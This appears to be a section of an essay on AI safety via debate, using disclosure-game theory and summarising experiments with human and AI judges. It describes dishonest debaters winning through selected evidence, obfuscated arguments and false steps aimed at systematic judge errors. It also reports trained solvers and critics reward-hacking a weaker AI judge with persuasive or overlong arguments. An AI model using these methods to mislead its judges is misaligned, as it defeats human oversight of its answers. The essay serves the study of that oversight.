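### Ten weak arguments against two strong ones

When arguments are independent pieces of evidence, the model becomes simple addition. The log-odds of an answer are the natural logarithm of the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Even odds correspond to 0. Each independent argument adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so the judge's final belief is

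prior log-odds + arguments for the answer − arguments against it

Suppose the question is whether a helmet is safe, and the judge starts at even odds. Ten ordinary test results show that it is, and each adds 1 to the log-odds that it is safe, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Two alarming accident reports suggest that it isn't, and each subtracts 3, which divides the odds by about 20. Nothing else bears on the question. All the evidence together gives 10 − 6 = 4, a 98% probability that the helmet is safe, so the honest answer is "safe". The debater arguing that it is unsafe shows its two reports first and then has only irrelevant facts left.

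| Arguments per side | Total for the true answer | Total for the false answer | Judge's log-odds | Judge's probability for the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 2% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 5% |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 98% |

The judge weighs every argument correctly, both debaters know everything, and nobody lies. Even so, she is almost certain of the wrong answer after each side makes two arguments, and two rounds of debate mislead her more than one. She favors the right answer only once each side has made seven arguments.

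In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters don't have to take opposite sides. If each had two arguments, both would answer 2%, because the judge would end up believing 2%. A debater that answered 98% would lose, so the honesty claim is false for this debate. Reversing the order of speaking would not expose the problem, because the sum is the same whoever goes first.

If each side can make ten arguments, the judge gets exactly the right answer without any skepticism, because every relevant argument favors one side, which presents it. Here the opposing sender fully makes up for the judge's lack of skepticism, but this takes as many turns as there are arguments on the longer list.

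Suppose the judge allows for selection and assumes that each side shows its strongest arguments first. After two rounds she still can't do much better than the naive judge, because the true side has shown two arguments worth 1, the false side has shown two worth 3, and either might have many more.

In round three, the false side reveals something irrelevant. A naive judge adds zero for it and moves to −3. A judge who allows for selection infers that the false side has no good arguments left, because it would have used one if it did. She concludes that its whole case is worth 6 and that any evidence she has not seen must favor the other answer.

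How far she should move depends on how much evidence she thinks remains. Like Rappoport's jurors, she needs a good idea of how much there was to find. If she knows that twelve arguments bear on the question, then seven are missing, each worth at most 1 to the true side, so the total evidence lies between −3 and +4. If she instead thinks the true side is equally likely to have any number of arguments from three to twelve, each worth 1, her probability for the true answer is about 65%, compared with 5% for the naive judge. If the range is only three to six, her probability is 23%, and she still picks the wrong answer.

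She also has to recognize that the false side's third argument is irrelevant. If that debater can keep producing facts like the recall, which look damaging until somebody explains them, it may never appear to run out of arguments.

Sometimes both sides have enough examples to meet the judge's request. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) describe a politician who asks two economists whether minimum-wage increases have gone with higher or lower productivity. She believes that 32 of 40 past cases support one side and 8 support the other, but she doesn't know which side has the 32. She has time to check four examples from each economist. Both can always supply four, so she learns nothing from the examples alone, however skeptical she is. If she asked for nine, one economist would run out. Heckett and Conitzer therefore look for judging rules that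 favor the side with more examples to choose from.

### Refuting a lie can be harder than telling it

Real debaters can make claims as well as reveal features. This can help the honest side, because a claim can cover a lot of evidence in a single turn. In the example above, the true side could say that the helmet passed ten tests worth 1 each. The false side would have to dispute a specific test, and the judge would check only that one. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are probably critical to debate's success.

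But claims can be false, and in a debate the opponent has to expose them. The premise that lies are easy to refute therefore replaces the assumption that nobody can forge evidence.

The premise clearly holds in some cases. Suppose a debater says that there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are 172. Its opponent asks for the count in each half of the range. The liar says 97 and 76, and the opponent disputes the second count because it knows the upper half contains 75. They keep halving the disputed range until, after ten divisions in all, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show that a judge with little computing power can settle questions far too hard for her to answer alone.

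Their opponent needs to know the right count for every half, however large the range. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original theory assumed the honest strategy could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many.

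Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes what can happen without such an all-knowing opponent. Suppose the question is whether a certain very large number has any prime factors other than itself. A standard test shows that it does, but the debaters can't find them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and divides this into two claims, that there are no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one claim must be false but can't tell which without finding a factor, so dividing the claim, which exposed the false prime count, doesn't expose this lie.

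Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who might accept that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. But when they ran debates between people on physics questions, they could construct similar arguments for every question they had been studying. Each of these "obfuscated arguments", as they call them, contained a few mistakes among many correct steps, and neither debater knew where the mistakes were. The honest debater can only say that some step is probably wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct.

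When an argument is obfuscated, the opponent's silence can be innocent, because they may have failed to find a mistake that is there. Suppose an argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step among a hundred, and the opponent has time to check ten. If there is a false step, the opponent misses it nine times in ten. A judge who hears no refutation should then put the chance that the argument is sound at 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. If the opponent could find every mistake, the judge could be certain the argument was sound.

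*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 outline of how a developer might argue that a system is safe, notes that a dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments to force a draw in classic debate protocols.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who bears the burden of proof. One debater breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other gives each a probability. The first debater then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, and it loses if neither debater can find a flaw. An honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as its opponent uses. Correct arguments also lose when a slight shift in the probabilities of the smaller claims would change their conclusions. A July 2026 revision corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined this condition wrongly.

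### Arguments the judge can't follow

A buyer can read a certificate in a second, but the judge in a debate over a proof of several thousand pages may not know what most of the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect that she could still check a single logical step if the debaters narrow their disagreement to one. They also imagine a debate of 100 statements in which she can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, such limits need not matter, since an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end. Irving and colleagues are less sure that people could judge arguments this way.

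If the judge misreads a step, the opponent may be unable to correct her. A rival with only a certificate couldn't correct the buyer who read every certificate as 0.2 too high. A debater can at least explain, but only in terms the judge understands.

A debater can also mislead by omission in a debate about claims. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make several correct claims that together gave a false impression. Their rules required the honest debater to dispute one claim, but each claim was true. They dealt with this by letting debaters also argue over which answer the claims supported.

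### Training fits the debaters to the judge

While a sender in a disclosure game works out what the receiver will conclude, a debater in training only needs to learn what wins. Irving and colleagues don't reward honesty under a separate definition, so the judge's verdict is the only training signal. If the judge takes selected evidence at face value, training will favor whichever selection persuades her, as in the ten-against-two debate.

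Models can also adapt to a judge without being trained on her verdicts. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gave models a description of the judge, such as a vindictive person who sympathized with vigilantes, and let them choose which side to defend. They tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one that matched their own earlier answers. Debaters who spoke second also had a significant advantage, which Kovařík and Carey describe as a warning sign.

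Even if the judge is good enough that honesty is the best strategy, the debaters still have to learn it in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats honesty as a property of the game's equilibrium and requires training to converge to that equilibrium. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

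Even when the verdict is correct, a debater may have many winning arguments to choose from. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that uses this freedom to influence what the judge learns about some other matter. In the protocol they analyze, the debater reports a probability at each step, and the opponent can successfully challenge it only if the error is large enough. The debater can therefore make small errors in a chosen direction without being successfully challenged. Each error conveys very little about the other matter, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while the debater's chance of winning barely changes.

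## How human and AI judges handle evidence chosen to persuade them

An honest debater wins only if the judge rewards honesty, and a judge may fail to do so because she is missing evidence or because she weighs it badly. An opponent can usually correct only the omissions, so what we can learn from an experiment depends on how much of the evidence the judges could see. When the debaters know things the judge can't look up, the experiment mainly tests whether debate makes up for omissions. The remaining errors are mostly errors of weighing if the judge can see all the evidence.

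Many of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, a disclosure game with one sender, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In most of them, the experimenters assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time.

### Debates about facts the judge doesn't have

Before 2025, the clearest gains from debate came from experiments where debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges of such debates did better than judges who heard one adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker AI judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that debate helped partly by revealing hidden evidence. On tasks with nothing hidden, Kenton, Siegel and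 colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Judges often begin with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of those views, and asked them whether claims about the disease were true. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o served as debaters and advisers, with scientific sources to cite. The judges could question them over three rounds and gave an answer before and after.

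Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Each figure covers 448 sessions, though each judge took part in several.

The single adviser, which presented a one-sided selection of evidence, persuaded people whichever side it took. When it argued against a judge's first answer, 75% of the judges who had been wrong switched to the correct answer, and 51% of those who had been right gave theirs up. The difference shows that judges could tell good cases from bad ones to some extent.

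The data show one small sign of skepticism. When an adviser defended a judge's initial answer, 19% of judges who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 10% of those who had started with the right answer abandoned it. Perhaps some judges noticed that even the best case for their view was weak. But these percentages come from 90 and 135 sessions, so the difference may be due to chance.

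Much of the benefit of debate went to judges who were already right. Judges with mainstream views moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser (consultancy). Skeptics were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, at 69.0% against 64.3%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues also measured the average squared distance between the judges' confidence and the truth, the same kind of loss used for the crash-test buyer. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, so with one adviser they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

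Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic flight and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each argued for one statement in a pair, in three turns of at most 100 words. The 507 human participants were split across five versions of the experiment. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

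Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. In a third version, judges who read a debate on one question and then answered a related one scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

These results are weaker than they look. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 judges who read a debate and 80 who heard an adviser. The debate group started well below 50%, so its judges would have gained almost nine points on average by guessing at random the second time. The adviser group started at about 50%, so guessing would not have raised its score. The groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which chance could produce in samples this small. Rahman and colleagues' larger study found a ten-point gap in the same direction and is better evidence that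 a second debater helps people.

### Would a language model notice what is missing?

In the Harvard experiment, people inferred too little from silence. We found no experiment that gives a language model the receiver's role in such a game, so we don't know whether AI judges are more or less skeptical than people.

*AbsenceBench* (June 2025), subtitled "Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing", tests whether models notice missing text. Newer models may do better than the subtitle suggests. A judge who notices a gap must also work out why the sender left it there, which is the second of the two steps that Hirshleifer and colleagues described. A model could be good at finding deleted lines and still infer nothing from a debater's silence.

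*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a disclosure game. It splits transcripts of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into separate pieces of evidence. Language models played the court and saw the evidence over three rounds, with either the most damaging or the most favorable pieces first. Without special instructions, the models roughly followed Bayes' rule, the larger ones more closely than the smaller ones.

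By the third round, however, the model had seen all the evidence. The prosecution could delay a fact but not withhold it, so the model never had to infer anything from an omission. The study tests how models weigh evidence and whether its order sways them.

One of the updating rules that Cheng and colleagues gave their models would suit a test of how models treat omitted evidence. It mixes the prior belief with the correct belief, as a cursed buyer does when she sees a blank box. Large models can approximate such a rule when a prompt describes it. The missing measurement is how cursed a model is (its χ) when a sender says nothing and the prompt gives no updating rule.

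An experimenter could test a model by having it play the receiver in the five-number game and comparing its guesses when the sender reports nothing with the true average of the withheld numbers. She would probably have to disguise the game, because a model that has read about unraveling might give the right answer from memory and still overlook an omission in a long debate.

### Arguments built to exploit bias

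Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied errors in how judges weigh evidence, using debates about detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They could interpret the story's facts but not invent any. The judges never read the story, and each debater opened with facts that favored its own side, so the judges saw selected evidence. But the openings were the same in every version of a debate, so the differences between versions came from how the debaters argued.

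Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit one of four known weaknesses in human judgment: relying too much on early information, mistaking length for quality, overlooking fallacies, and trusting jargon. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for choosing the real culprit.

The rewriting moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In a balanced design, this means judges sided with the biased debater about 59% of the time, compared with 50% in an even contest. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have a smaller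 effect.

Recognizing the manipulation seems to have helped judges resist it. About 30% of judges could say afterward which side was biased, and they had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Since Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Speaking order had a larger effect than the rewriting. When the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, 63% of judges chose correctly, compared with 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker won about 60% of the verdicts whether or not it was right. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the first speakers may have happened to accuse the guiltier-looking suspects. The AI judge mentioned earlier was instead biased toward the second speaker.

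Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, who looked to things like motive and opportunity. Physical evidence may be harder for a debater to explain away, but people who look for it may also be more careful readers. Liu and colleagues therefore say the pattern doesn't establish that directing judges toward physical evidence would make them more accurate.

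These debaters used biased arguments because they were instructed to. Some evidence suggests that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, models debated 145 questions with no settled answer and won more often when defending positions they had said they believed. However, when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.

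### AI judges who could have worked it out

The AI judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues probably already knew most of the facts from their training. Before reading a debate, they were right far more often than people were.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
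| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemma-3-4b | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly gained. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, but the drop was just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.068). Consultancy also lowered that model's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and this drop was significant. Gemma-3-4b, a much smaller model, was fairly accurate at the start but finished no better than chance. Its result resembles the ten-against-two debate, where the judge would have done better without the first few rounds.

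Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. This fits the earlier experiments with hidden passages. It would also explain why debate helped people here but not most AI judges, though people and models differ in many other ways.

They also instructed AI judges to hold true or false general beliefs about each topic. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. With a true belief, it went from 91% to 93%. The debate seems to have strengthened whatever the judge already believed, much as the Berlin receivers were less skeptical when skepticism would have hurt their pride. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, rising from 4% to 20% with a false belief. The prompt told the judges both to argue from the assigned view and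 to revise it for good reasons, so judges that kept their view may have been following instructions.

Elasky and colleagues removed the hidden information by letting the judge see the whole problem and the whole answer. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. In the debates, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. In the comparison condition, the proposer simply defended its answer.

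Judges received macro-F1 scores, which average how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Stronger model, then judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Change in score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 13% | +14.0 points |
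| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 65% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | 59% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | 52% | −0.2 points |

The gain in the third row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, but it remained significant. The last two changes were not.

Where the critic helped, the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. When judges heard only from the proposer, they tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. In training, endorsing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards the model for flawed work.

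Elasky and colleagues say that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. The two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing met neither condition. Once a critic had spoken, those judges checked the answer much less often and merely reported that the critic disagreed.

In any disclosure game, verifiable evidence protects a receiver only if she verifies it. A critic who names an input on which a program fails gives the judge something like the laboratory's certificate, because the judge can work out what the program does with that input. If the judge notes the objection without checking it, it amounts to cheap talk.

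Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The pairs that gained were also the most capable, so the two conditions may only reflect general ability. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

### Errors that a debater can aim for

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, consider what such weaknesses mean for the honesty claim. As Carro and colleagues summarize the argument, a dishonest debater can win if the judge's errors are systematic, so the judge's accuracy on the worst claims a debater can bring matters more than her average accuracy.

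Suppose a judge is right about 99 claims in 100. If her mistakes are random, a liar can't count on one, but if she always misjudges claims about probability, he can make the false step in his case a claim about probability and win every time. Protocols that narrow a dispute to a single step, as in the prime-counting example, make this easier because the liar decides where to put the false step.

None of the experiments with judges measures this worst case. Carro and colleagues assigned statements to their debaters, so the debaters couldn't look for ones that judges get wrong. Liu and colleagues chose their four weaknesses from published research and didn't tailor the arguments to individual judges. A debater trained against a particular judge might find better weaknesses to exploit than either team did.

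Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury might help, since a liar would have to exploit several people's weaknesses at once. They also predict that a jury with shared biases will fail in the same way as a single judge. A formula in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, shows why. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the jury's error is

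ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Compared with a single judge, three judges reduce the variance by two thirds if their errors are independent, but by only 13% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. In that study, the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best of ten three-judge juries 89.61%, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes.

Carro and colleagues found that juries worked better for human judges than for AI judges. When they combined human judges' answers into votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss the case after reading the debate did not raise accuracy further. AI juries' votes did not improve significantly after the debates, and increasing the jury from three to seven judges did not help significantly either.

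Discussion could even make AI juries less accurate. In three-judge juries made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely as one in the majority to change its answer. A lone judge with a true belief switched 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a lone judge with a false belief. When Carro and colleagues required a unanimous verdict, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In mixed juries of several companies' models, a lone judge was more likely to switch if its belief was false, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge juries from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports the call for diversity, but the mixed juries also had varied personas, so the improvement may not be due to the mix of models.

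### What happens when debaters train against a judge

All of these debaters followed instructions, but a debater in training gets thousands of chances to discover what a judge rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic makes the judge harder to fool. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking is learning to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task.

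Kenton and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model that never changed, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge. Each problem went as follows:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, now in the role of critic, reads the solution and comments on it.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is correct.
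4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest.

In a comparison run without a critic, the solver soon learned to persuade the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. With a critic, the correlation lasted much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% versus 72.6% without. Training directly on the correct answers, which isn't possible for questions nobody can check, reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points. Without correct answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so when to stop training. Part of the stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch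 trained the solver.

The judge here could read the whole solution, so the critic revealed no hidden facts and must have helped by pointing out errors the judge would otherwise have missed. The solver learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner, but letting the solver rebut the critique made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore matter in training even though they made no difference to the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested.

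The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer comments until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training made the solver more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

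Kenton and colleagues corrected the judge's weighing error by penalizing critiques that ran over a limit of at most 150 words. The limit kept the contest balanced, but the critic had to leave things out and could not explain some errors fully.

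## Rules that stand in for a skeptical receiver

Kenton and colleagues' word limit kept the critic from exploiting the judge's taste for long arguments without changing how the judge reasoned. Receivers may need similar protection when senders stay silent, because most never get the quick feedback that taught the Harvard subjects to guess lower. If buyers don't think less of a helmet whose box shows no score, a law can require the company to print it, or someone the buyers trust can rate the helmet lower for them.

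Suppose a consumer magazine rates helmets and buyers adopt its ratings. The magazine prints the score of any company that discloses one and gives every other company the same rating r. It could set r at zero, the harshest possible penalty for not disclosing, or higher, to allow for companies that have no score to disclose.

### What each response to silence costs

In Dye's model, each company has a score with probability p and can't prove that it has none. Companies with scores above r print them, and those with scores below r prefer the magazine's rating. The buyers' expected loss is

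(1 − p) × [1/12 + (1/2 − r)²] + p × r³/3

The first part comes from untested helmets, which average 1/2 but get a rating of r. The second comes from companies that hide a score below r. Setting r at 1/2 gives the same result as having buyers who infer nothing from silence.

| Chance that a company has a score (p) | Assume the worst (r = 0) | Face value (r = 1/2) | Best fixed rating | Loss with the best rating | Loss if every company with a score must print it |
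|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.063 | 0.41 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.052 | 0.33 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| 0.86 (6/7) | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.27 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| 0.96 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.17 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

Assuming the worst does make every company with a score print it. But when p is 0.75, it also rates the quarter of helmets that were never tested at zero. The resulting loss is 0.083, the same as if buyers knew nothing about any helmet. Assuming the worst gives a smaller loss than face value only when p is above 6/7.

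The magazine doesn't need to know p exactly. When p is 0.75, any rating between about 0.15 and 0.5 beats face value. But the magazine can still go wrong by copying a rating from a different market. The best rating is 1/11 where 99% of companies have scores. Using that rating where only 75% have scores gives a loss of 0.063, which is worse than face value.

### Compulsory disclosure

The last column of the table shows why a disclosure law is attractive. If every company with a score prints it, only untested helmets come in blank boxes, so the naive buyer's estimate of 1/2 is correct without her having to learn anything.

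A disclosure law can also help a receiver when no interpretation of silence would. Shaofei Jiang's *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (2020) describes a manufacturer that wants a regulator to approve a new aircraft. The design is equally likely to be good or bad, and if it is bad, the manufacturer has evidence of a fault with probability 2/3. The regulator gains 1 from approving a good design and loses 2 from approving a bad one, so she approves only if the probability that it is good is at least 2/3. If manufacturers hide every fault, a silent manufacturer's design is good with probability 1/2, so she rejects everything, including the good designs. If a law forced manufacturers to disclose known faults, that probability would rise to 3/4. She would approve the silent manufacturers' designs and gain 1/6 on average across all designs, instead of nothing.

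But to enforce the law, the authorities have to know who has evidence, which is what the receiver didn't know. A company with a bad score can claim that nobody tested its helmet. When p is 0.75 and buyers are naive, the law does better than the magazine's best rating only if at least 48% of the companies that would rather hide their scores obey it. The clinical trials that missed their reporting deadline show that compliance can't be taken for granted.

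A sender who has to report his findings truthfully can still avoid learning bad news by choosing what to investigate, like the drug company whose test lets half of the bad drugs pass. Escudé finds that the receiver does best if the sender can prove only that the state is certainly high, and can prove nothing about inconclusive findings. This is better for her than full verifiability because the sender then has a reason to investigate fully, and he reveals what he learns. A regulator could come close to this by giving no credit for any evidence short of conclusive proof.

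### Why a cleverer penalty doesn't help

When p is 0.75, the best fixed rating is 1/3, which is also what a rational buyer infers in equilibrium. If the magazine raises r slightly, a few more companies hide their scores, but those scores are almost equal to r, so the rating is almost right for them. Only the companies that were already silent matter, and the best rating for them is their average quality. A rational buyer's estimate must also equal that average.

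Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) show in *Evidence Games* that, in a class of disclosure games, a receiver who can commit to a policy in advance does no better than one who responds to what she sees. This suggests that the magazine would not gain from a more elaborate policy, such as a bonus for companies that admit to bad scores.

"Evidence Games: Truth and Commitment" gives the example of a dean who wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence, such as a rejected paper, that they are worth only 30. The last group hides its evidence, so the dean pays 50 to anyone who shows nothing. To get that group to show its evidence, he would have to pay professors worth 30 more than those worth 60, and he would rather pay both groups 50.

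Hart and colleagues need several conditions:

- The sender wants a higher decision whatever he knows.
- He can show everything he has, or pass for a sender who has less. If A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.
- Whatever the receiver believes, her expected payoff rises up to one best decision and falls beyond it.
- A sender who would do equally well either way tells the whole truth, and there is always a tiny chance that he tells it regardless.

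Dropping any one of these conditions can break the result. The theorem also has only one sender, and the receiver commits to a definite decision after each message, not to a lottery.

In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) reached a similar conclusion for a listener who can only accept or reject a request. With finitely many states, for any rule that minimizes her errors, there is an equilibrium in which she is willing to follow it even after hearing the speaker. Their result also covers speakers who can show only some of their facts and so select their evidence.

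Suppose a helmet has two independent test scores, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a buyer wants it only if they add up to at least 1. The company chooses one score to show her. If she takes that score at face value and buys when it is above 1/2, she makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If she buys only when it is above 2/3, she is wrong a sixth of the time, and no rule does better. She can use the higher cutoff in place of skepticism, without thinking about the score she hasn't seen.

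Glazer and Rubinstein also give an example in which commitment does help. The state is 1 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6, and the speaker can prove state 2 but not state 1. The listener chooses among A, B and C. She gains 1 from A in state 1 or B in state 2, loses 1 from A in state 2 or B in state 1, and gets 0 from C. In both states, the speaker prefers A to B and B to C.

If the receiver can commit to choosing C after silence, a speaker in state 2 proves the state to get B, and she earns 0.6 on average. But then only speakers in state 1 are silent, and she would rather give them A. If she can't commit, speakers in state 2 also stay silent, hoping to get A, and she earns only 0.2. The example does not meet Hart and colleagues' third condition, because in state 1 the receiver likes the middle option least. It is worth announcing a harsh penalty for silence in cases like this,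 where the receiver will later want to waive it.

Choosing the winner of a debate is more like accepting or rejecting than like setting a salary. Jiang shows that Hart and colleagues' way of picking an equilibrium can fail when the receiver has only a few options. In the aircraft example, if the regulator rejects everyone, manufacturers that know of faults lose nothing by admitting them. But if they all did, she would start approving manufacturers that stayed silent, and those with faults would hide them again.

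### The right to silence, and senders who dislike hiding things

Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to the right to remain silent. In the United States, a judge or jury may not hold a defendant's refusal to provide information against him. In terms of the helmet model, this requires jurors to read silence at face value. Hart and colleagues conclude that the law should allow adverse inferences, and point to England, where a 1994 law allows them when a defendant relies in court on something he didn't mention when questioned.

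The argument depends on measuring success by how closely the verdict fits the facts. The model leaves out another purpose a right to silence may also have, which is to stop the police from forcing people to talk. Its estimate of the loss of accuracy from the right depends on how often silence is innocent. In the table, the face-value rule's loss is 0.006 higher than that of the best fixed estimate when half the senders have nothing to show, but 0.034 higher when only 4% do.

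The theorem also assumes that people don't mind hiding evidence. Osun and Ozbay tested it with a simple laboratory game in *Evidence Games* and found that, contrary to the theorem, commitment had value. They attribute this to lying aversion. A summary from Osun's consulting firm, Bates White, also titled *Evidence Games*, reports that commitment raised the sender's reward and made the receiver's evaluation more accurate.

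In the dean's problem, for example, suppose hiding bad evidence feels as bad to a professor as losing 15 in salary. If the dean can't commit, a professor with bad evidence gets 30 for revealing it and 50 for hiding it. The 50 feels like 35, so he hides it. If the dean instead promises 40 for bad evidence and 55 for none, hiding feels like 40, the same as revealing, so a professor who tells the truth when indifferent reveals. The dean's expected squared error falls from 150 to 37.5. He needs the promise because, once he has seen the bad evidence, he would rather pay 30.

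When a receiver fails to draw an inference, a designer can usually aim for the conclusion a rational receiver would reach. In AI debate, the designer can write that conclusion into the rules, and an AI judge will probably follow a written rule more consistently than a buyer would. But debaters will also learn to exploit the rules.

### Counting an unanswered point as conceded

Competent opponents answer the points they can, so a judge who draws no conclusion from an unanswered point makes the same omission error as a buyer who ignores a blank box. This rule specifies the conclusion she must draw. The five-grade game in which the rival could disprove wrong grades already used a version of it, since the buyer accepted any grade the rival did not disprove.

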